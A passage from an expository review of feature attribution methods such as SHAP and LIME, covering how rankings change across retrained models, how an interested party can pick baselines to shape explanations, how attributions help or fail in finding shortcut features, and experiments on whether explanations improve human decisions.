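$$\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f').$$

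No ranking can then have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it orders the features as each model does.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** it puts one feature of every pair ahead of the other. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the prediction.

The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. A stable ranking then puts $j$ first for $f'$ as well. But $f'$ relies more on $k$, so the ranking is not faithful to $f'$. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer verifies step by step.

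The assumption holds only when two features are both highly correlated and about equally important. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped between retrained models 48% of the time, close to chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. Among 32,581 loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable, though the highest correlation was 0.86.

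Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10%. This does not mean that most features in those datasets change places.

Errors in computing the scores explain only a small part of the instability. Across neural networks retrained on the breast cancer data, 87% of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10%. When the researchers kept one network and changed only the background cases for Kernel SHAP, 11% of the pairs did.

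Reasons for individual decisions can change too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used. Because the correlation was deliberate, the simulation shows how a lender's reasons could vary but not how often they do.

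Rankings for individual cases can be more stable on average than overall rankings, although Caraker and colleagues argue that they are at least as unstable. If salary clearly matters most for half the applicants and bonus for the other half, the two may be nearly tied overall, so their overall order can easily change while each applicant's top reason stays the same.

### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's SHAP importance across them. This leaves interchangeable features roughly tied and reduces random variation in the order of the others. In the simulated lending data, averaging made every applicant's top reason stable, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases.

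The number of models needed depends on the average gap $\Delta$ between two features' scores and on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of that gap between models. To bring the flip rate down to 5%, the lender needs about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For the two tumour measures this is about 120, and averages of 25 models still flipped 29.8% of the time.

Averaging requires extra training and loses information about the model in use. Suppose the lender uses $0.7a + 0.3b$ and an applicant's tax record understates her income by one unit. Correcting it would raise her score by 0.7, but averaging the two income models gives each record a weight of 0.5. Caraker and colleagues accept this loss and distinguish explaining one model from explaining what models of its class tend to learn. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values beside the average,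 with a warning about instability.

### When the explainer has an interest

In the cases discussed so far, nobody had a reason to prefer one explanation over another. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. For example, an applicant refused by a bank may want to contest the decision, while the bank would prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds to contest it.

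They argue that a complicated model has no single correct attribution. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, and it can defend many of the possible choices. An examiner may be able to show that an explanation is inconsistent with the model, but not that the bank should have chosen a different defensible one. The explanation then cannot give the applicant the help she needs to find out whether the decision was wrong or unfair.

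In the loan example, changing only the baseline changes the reasons given for the refusal. Each reference customer below has a score of 0 and would be approved. The attributions are Baseline Shapley values for the same refused applicant.

| Reference customer | Short history | High credit use | Delinquency | Recent inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has none of the four problems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
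| Has only high credit use | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Has only a short history | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

A bank that feared complaints from young applicants, who often have short credit histories, could use the last customer for comparison and report that short history contributed nothing. The comparison would be accurate, and all three rows satisfy the Shapley axioms.

Bordt and colleagues produced a similar shift with an artificial dataset of two population groups. When they changed the reference data from one group to the whole dataset, almost all the attribution moved from one feature to the other. They also trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. These are selected examples and don't measure how often a lender could change the top reason. Researchers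 have also shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations misleading.

A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by prescribing the method and the baseline. Bordt and colleagues accept that some settings have sensible defaults and that tests can rule out unreasonable methods. But the bank would still choose the model, and an examiner would find it hard to object to one that predicts well. Requiring a readable model would not remove this choice, since both income formulas are readable.

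Bordt and colleagues advise that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example for discrimination. An applicant who receives only the explanation cannot do this.

### Whether the disagreement matters

One reply is that disagreement between methods is harmless because the methods address different questions. Han and colleagues say that explanations fitted to different neighbourhoods can each be accurate in their own domain. A car's current and average speeds can also differ without either being wrong. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that their comparison mixes methods that measure different things, and answer that this is their point.

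The reply works if the reader knows which question each method answers and chooses the question before seeing the results. Participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues mostly explained their choice of method by its reputation or by how sensible its answer looked. A bank with an interest in the outcome can compute several attributions and then decide which question to answer.

The reply doesn't apply to retrained models, where the method and the question stay the same. Whether the disagreement matters depends on what the reader wants to claim. An officer checking an applicant's file only needs to know how the bank's current model uses it, so models the bank never deployed are irrelevant. But a researcher who concludes that a tumour's perimeter is a better predictor than its area is making a claim about tumours, and another training run might have led her to the opposite conclusion.

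Someone with two conflicting attributions should first check whether they use the same units and baseline. If a conflict remains, she can run the model on the change she has in mind and see its effect on the output, without relying on any feature ranking. If she cannot run the model, she should not treat either ranking as settled.

Supporting a claim that goes beyond one model requires retraining the model several times and counting how often the order of the features changes. Caraker and colleagues suggest a significance test on the average gap between two features, treating them as tied if the test statistic is below 1.96. But passing the test shows only that the average gap is probably not zero. By their formula, if a pair barely passes with 25 models, about 35% of individual models would still reverse the order.

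If the explanation comes from someone with opposing interests, she should ask which method and reference data they used, and whether they fixed both before seeing the result. She can also ask for the scores under a second baseline. In the loan example, those scores would be enough to show her that the short history the bank scored at 0 can also score 4.

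## Using attributions to find faults in a model

A loan officer uses an attribution to understand one decision, but an engineer or auditor may have to decide whether to trust, repair or withdraw the whole model. Her main worry is that the model relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. Such a model can pass an accuracy test if the test data contain the same correlation, and then fail elsewhere. If an attribution highlights the label, she may catch the fault before anyone uses the model.

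### Faults that attributions helped to expose

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this use in the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might use. After they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

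The students answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study, also with biased husky and wolf images, that had two comparison groups. One saw no explanations, and the other saw maps computed from the image without the model. These maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers. Drawing attention to parts of a picture is therefore not enough to help, although random highlights did seem to help people judge hotel reviews.

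Ribeiro and colleagues also had people choose between two text classifiers that sorted writing about atheism from writing about Christianity. One was right for 94.0% of test messages but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, because it relied on giveaways in the messages, such as authors' names. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of the giveaways, was right for 88.6% of the messages and 69.0% of the web pages. The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy, but crowd workers who compared explanations of the two were good at picking the better one. Other workers with no expertise in machine learning improved the worse classifier by marking words to delete.

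In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a fault that nobody had planted in an image classifier. The classifier recognised horses and other objects very accurately in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They explained its answers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. For some horse pictures, the resulting relevance map concentrated on a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's support for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". For a deep network trained on the same task, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly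 changed the network's output.

Before they drew any attribution maps, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) had reason to suspect that systems for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. Several published systems had been trained on positive and negative cases from different sources, so anything that identified the source also identified the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they trained similar networks and found that these lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

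They then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. A network might react to any unfamiliar edit, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported p-values, no random swap lowered the positive image's log-odds by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's by more.

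### Planted faults

To measure how often attributions miss a fault, researchers have to know the faults in advance. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault. They trained one network on photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could then classify backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut, and the attribution maps did emphasise the background. They trained another network with wrong labels on a tenth of its pictures. The maps for the mislabelled pictures closely resembled maps from a network trained on the correct labels, with a visual similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

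In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median rating for a sound model was 4 with the gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median fell to 2 with the gradient or SmoothGrad but stayed at 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants said that this model's maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with the other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. People who cannot check the predictions might rely on the maps more.

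Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when users do not know which fault to look for. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to images of a single class, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

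The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled a map that highlights nothing except the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses the tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores it | Dogs, model uses the tag | Dogs, model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
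| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether the model used it or ignored it. For dogs, the difference between the two cases was small, and the gradient maps highlighted the tag more when the model ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

An engineer who does not suspect a tag may also look only at untagged images. For these images, the maps of faulty and normal hand X-ray models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. The lower similarities mean that the fault changed the maps. But an engineer with a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

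Two hundred people then rated models with and without a planted fault. Half of them learned beforehand what kinds of shortcut might be present. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Shown with the predictions | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

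People with SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a median rating of 4, so the maps made them more hesitant about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and scores for how strongly the model responded to named concepts, including the shortcut. Someone has to think of a concept before a method can score it, so this success again depended on knowing what to look for.

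### What tests from 2025 and 2026 add

The tag in the horse pictures was a bright shape with sharp edges, which might stand out in a map whatever the model had learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their accuracy, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

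All five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average importance, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the case of the horse tag.

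A map that highlights a watermark can still be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermarks did affect their outputs. But such a map can mislead an engineer who takes it as proof that the network learned a shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger for the horse tag, because the two classifiers had different maps and also responded differently when the tag was removed.

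The opposite error occurs when the shortcut is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on pictures of sheep with a red square in the corner. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows, but GradCAM highlighted the sheep because there was no square to highlight. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a combination of methods detected every shortcut studied in medical models, but no single method was best for all shortcuts. For example, rulers in skin photographs were easier to find with one method, and changes in brightness with another.

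Language models can learn shortcuts from very few examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted the names of chosen actors into about 0.3% of the film reviews used to train GPT-2, linking each name to either praise or criticism. The model then correctly classified 84% of positive reviews with their original names, but only 54% when they contained the name linked to criticism. A feature that occurs in 0.3% of texts is absent from about three in four random samples of 100 texts, so an engineer could read 100 explanations without seeing it. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls the selection of examples crucial to successful debugging.

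*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts without using attributions. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that can check any text. The researchers keep the patterns that are statistically associated with an answer, then have another language model edit each pattern out of texts without changing their meaning. If the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated answer, the classifier was using the pattern.

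They applied this to two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. The editing test confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, so a correlation in the training data does not show which models use it. When the task was to sort reviews by sentiment, the test confirmed no patterns, and retraining to remove the suspected ones did not help.

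### Suggesting a fault and clearing a model

The successes and failures are compatible because they concern different inferences. In the horse and X-ray cases, researchers used the map to choose what to test, then established the fault by changing the tag or marker and running the model again. Those results would hold even if the map had highlighted the tag only for its sharp edges. In the planted-fault studies, people had to judge the model from the explanations and predictions, without such an experiment.

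Some made-up numbers show how little a map may prove by itself. Suppose that 10% of models trained on some collection of X-rays rely on a tag, and that maps of tagged images highlight it for 90% of these models and for 80% of the others. If an engineer sees the tag highlighted, the probability that her model relies on it is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.8}\approx 0.11,$$

barely more than before. The map can still be valuable if she had never thought of the tag, because she can now swap it and find out. If her images contain no tags, their maps will show none for any model, and the probability stays at 10%.

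A clean-looking map can also hide a fault that is present in the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 classes in their collection and missed that their deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the picture. They noticed this only after a program grouped the maps by similarity, and confirmed it by changing the padding. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues worked, quotes Janizek as saying that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many. A blurred background is even harder to notice, because a map that highlights it shows no distinct object that looks out of place. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies when people use SHAP or Integrated Gradients to infer whether a model is sensitive to a spurious feature.

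A low score can be ambiguous even when it is accurate. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to whole parts of a prompt that asks a language model to write code. Irrelevant parts that they added without changing the output received very low scores. But if a real requirement scores near zero, the model may have ignored it, or may have met it even if the prompt had left it out. A developer can test the code to find out which.

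An engineer can therefore use attributions to identify signals the model may be wrongly relying on, but should base a decision to repair or withdraw the model on an experiment. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class linked to it. The engineer should then change the signal in many images and compare the effect with that of similar but irrelevant changes. A negative result rules out reliance only on the signal she tested. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks also responded to the position of the patient's shoulders, which a test of the markers alone would have missed.

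### Selective reporting

Researchers have more reason to publish a map that exposes a striking fault than one that shows nothing, so inspection probably works less often than the famous successes suggest. These successes can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many faulty models passed the same inspection. In the planted-fault experiments, researchers can count misses, but the results depend on which faults they chose, and a large tag may be easier to find than faults that occur by accident.

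This objection does not undermine the faults that researchers confirmed by experiment. The model classified the Ferrari with a pasted tag as a "horse", regardless of how many other models they had examined. The objection does affect how an engineer should divide her time, since some faults came to light without attribution maps. The X-ray networks' poor results at other hospitals had revealed a problem before anyone looked at a map, and *UNMASK* found shortcuts without any maps. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes that repair methods typically assume someone has already identified the shortcut. To measure how much attributions help find shortcuts, researchers would have to give teams the same models with and without attributions and count the confirmed faults, including faults that nobody had told the teams to expect.

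## Whether attributions improve decisions about individual cases

Many experiments have compared how well people decide individual cases with and without explanations, for example when a doctor diagnoses a patient or an analyst reviews a suspicious payment. The decision maker usually sees the model's prediction anyway, so an attribution is useful only if she decides better with both than with the prediction alone. In most of the experiments, the prediction helped and the attribution added little. Explanations helped more when they pointed people to something they could easily check or had been unable to use.

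### What an explanation could be worth

Guo and colleagues measure usefulness in the units of the decision itself. They start from a decision task, which consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before any evidence arrives, and a payoff $u(a,s)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. For any piece of information $V$, they define the benchmark

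$$R_V = \mathbb E_V\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb E\big[u(a,s)\mid V\big]\Big].$$

This is the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who sees $V$, works out the probability of each state and picks the best action. Nobody with the same information can do better on average.

Suppose the payoffs in their biopsy example are 1 for finding disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 for doing nothing. Suppose also that 40% of patients have an 80% probability of disease given their records, and the rest have a 10% probability. Someone who ignores the records should order no biopsies, because the overall probability of disease is only 38%, and her average payoff is 0.5. An ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the high-risk group and averages $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.5=0.62$. A real doctor might recognise only half of that group, because the relevant entry is easy to miss in a long record, and would average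 0.56. If explanations help her recognise three-quarters of the group, she averages 0.59.

Guo and colleagues distinguish three values of an explanation:

| Value | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Ideal use of the record, against the same action for everyone | 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 |
| Human-complementary | Ideal use of the record, against the best use of the doctor's unaided decisions | 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06 |
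| Behavioural | The doctor with the explanation, against the doctor without it | 0.59 − 0.56 = 0.03 |

Researchers can estimate the theoretic and human-complementary values before they show anyone an explanation. If the human-complementary value is close to zero, doctors already use nearly everything in the record, so an explanation can do little to improve their decisions. Only the behavioural value requires an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the explanation.

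The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation computed from the features and the prediction, because it can only rearrange the information they already contain. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs. Guo and colleagues also describe two kinds of people who fall short of this ideal. One works from a blurred version of the record, so attribution scores may make it easier to arrive at the right probability. The other has the right probabilities but chooses inconsistently between actions.

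The result assumes that the reasoner sees all the model's inputs and knows how features and predictions relate to disease. Both assumptions often fail. If an analyst's screen omits some of the inputs, she learns something new from a large score for a hidden one. A doctor new to a model does not know how often it is right, or for which patients. The theorem therefore leaves room for explanations to help, but anyone who expects a benefit must say which human limitation the explanation will overcome.

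### Hotel reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse two experiments with opposite results. In the hotel-review experiment, LIME highlights helped people only slightly more than random highlights. Showing people two similar reviews instead raised their accuracy by 0.08, more than random highlights did but less than LIME highlights. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01.

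The difference seems to lie in how well people could do without help. They were poor judges of deception, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. For the product reviews, people's own decisions already reflected almost everything that most of the explanations contained about the right answer. Guo and colleagues recommend a pilot without explanations to measure the room for improvement. However, they made this diagnosis after they knew the results, and two tasks are too few to show how well it would predict results on new ones.

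Room for improvement also does not explain why random highlights worked. A LIME heatmap contains real evidence about deception because it reflects a model that has learned to detect deception. An ideal reasoner who saw only the heatmap could have gained 40% to 50% of the theoretical value. Random highlights contain no such evidence, yet they produced about 70% of the improvement.

### Clinicians and a biased model

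Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Regulators hope explanations will reduce it, and the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI clear enough for clinicians to review. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in which Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance.

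Researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and showed them real cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They assessed two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six, for example so that it rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced each prediction.

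Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have helped moderately, done nothing or done slight harm. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

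For the model biased by age, the heatmaps gave a clue to the fault by highlighting areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age but not of pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, work out why a model might respond to bone, and decide how far to discount the prediction. Jabbour similarly argues that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Clinicians might have found a row labelled "age" in a table of scores easier to question.

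Heatmaps also added little when the model had no planted fault. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might only reflect another look at the scan, because the neurosurgeons saw the map after the prediction.

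*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports an experiment in which 121 participants detected 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule and 60% to 62% with AI advice. Some participants saw feature contributions with the advice, others saw similar cases, and the rest saw figures on the model's performance. All three groups did about equally well. Since nobody received the advice without supporting information, the experiment cannot show that feature contributions caused any of the improvement, although the paper's title suggests that explanations helped.

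### Fraud analysts became more confident

Medical images make attributions hard to read, so tables should be a more favourable test. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, among them credit applications, maternal health records and real financial transactions. For each case, participants saw either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features. The screen layout stayed the same.

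None of the eight variants made a detectable difference to accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19, all within the range of chance. The typical review took up to 16% longer. However, participants' confidence, which they rated as weak, moderate or strong, rose. Conditional Shapley values increased the odds of a higher rating by 58%, and two other variants increased them by 55% and 49%.

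Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much. Their results are consistent with automation bias but do not establish it, because analysts who were underconfident at first could also become more confident without changing their decisions. A direct test would check whether explanations made analysts accept more of the model's mistakes.

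The estimates of accuracy are also imprecise. For conditional Shapley values, the reported standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.68 to 1.44. If analysts decide 80% of cases correctly without explanations, that interval corresponds to between 73% and 85% correct with them. An experiment would need about 6,000 independent reviews in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 82%, but this one had only 3,735 reviews across nine conditions. Its results can therefore rule out a large improvement but not a small one, which might still be worthwhile for a bank that reviews thousands of payments a day.

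### Do better scores on faithfulness tests mean more useful explanations?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared people's reactions with standard measures of explanation quality. Participants rated the variants with the best deletion and insertion scores the least clear of the eight. The first filled in absent features with zeros, and the second filled them in from past cases with selected model outputs. Across all the variants, none of the measures were associated with greater clarity or confidence. These comparisons concern what people thought of the explanations, and since accuracy hardly differed between variants, they provide little evidence about whether more faithful scores lead to better decisions.

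*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several image studies that also found weak links between explanation metrics and how well people perform. Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between these metrics and how accurately people classified images with AI. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output from saliency maps. People's performance had no clear relation to the maps' correctness, and for some datasets the relation was negative. But the maps came from different methods, so they also differed in appearance and complexity, and people could often recognise the object without any map.

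Baer and colleagues designed an experiment that avoids both problems. They showed 200 people irregular curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added valley, which was hard to find among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap marked the stretch but did not reveal the class, so participants still had to look at the curve underneath.

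Each participant saw heatmaps of one quality level, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked region covering the correct stretch of the curve. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% correct predictions. At the end, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
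|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with the 70% and 55% correct heatmaps did much worse than people with fully correct ones, but reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. If real methods differ in correctness by about this much, the experiment does not show whether choosing the more faithful one would help anyone.

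Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, and nine of those 23 described the wrong pattern. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Among those who saw the 55% heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did little better than guessing. Among those who saw fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed.

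Every participant had a heatmap, so the experiment does not show whether a heatmap that is 70% correct is better than none. It also measured how well people predict an AI rather than how well they decide. The simulated AI was always right, so anyone who learned its rule also learned the right answer. But a clinician could learn to predict the biased pneumonia model perfectly and still need to reject its advice.

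People can predict a model's output from its attributions without learning much about the model. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 335 people to predict how a model would classify wines, incomes or types of forest from five features. Participants who saw attributions with positive and negative bars did better than those who saw no explanation. In earlier sessions, 20 students had explained their reasoning aloud, and all who saw such bars roughly added them up. Adding the bars works for Shapley values because of completeness. But a loan officer already has the prediction and gains nothing by recovering it from the bars. Participants did learn something, since those who had practised with attributions generally stayed ahead once the bars were removed.

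### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between 2020 and mid-2023. One experiment can supply several effect sizes, although Guo and colleagues describe the paper as a meta-analysis of 370 studies. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

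Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference to either result. This finding covers all kinds of explanations, not just attributions, and comes from comparing experiments that also differ in their tasks and participants. Explanations could therefore help in some settings and do harm in others, even if their average effect is near zero.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such settings in the same 74 papers. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People and the AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 when people had both explanations and this feedback, but fell short of it by 0.31 when they had explanations without feedback.

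The figure of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so Berger and colleagues do not claim that feedback caused the difference. But there is good reason to expect feedback to matter, because real people, unlike the ideal reasoner, have to learn from the outcomes of past cases which explanations tend to accompany wrong predictions. Such feedback can be scarce at work. A lender, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

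A newer collection of experiments gives a more favourable result for explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) use AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro et al. treat this result as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The result also may not apply to feature attributions, because generative AI can explain itself in ordinary sentences instead of lists of scores. Finally, the improvement need not mean that people learned to spot the AI's mistakes, because if the AI is better than they are, they improve just by following it more often.

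### Cheaper checks and overlooked information

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that over-reliance is partly a choice. Checking advice takes effort, and people skip it when the effort seems greater than the likely benefit. In the paper's experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do without them. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and relied on wrong advice more. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. Earlier experiments may have found no benefit because using their explanations took as much effort as doing the task unaided.

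Suppose that 10% of the payments a model flags are legitimate, and that wrongly blocking one costs a bank \$200. A check that caught every mistake would save an average of \$20 per flagged payment, so if a full investigation takes \$30 of an analyst's time, the bank does better to accept every flag. But suppose an attribution shows that a flag rests mainly on a new delivery address, which the analyst can verify for \$5. If verifying the address catches half of the mistakes, it saves an average of \$10 per payment checked, which is more than the \$5 it costs.

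How much an attribution helps depends on what the analyst has to check. It can help her find a doubtful entry in a file, but it doesn't make it easier to judge whether the model gives a correct entry the right weight. The clinicians with the biased model had to make this harder judgment, because the X-ray and the patient's age were accurate but the model used them wrongly.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the advice. Guo and colleagues disagree. A warning that a model is unreliable for a certain type of patient can help a doctor decide when to rely on her own observations, even though it does not verify any single prediction.

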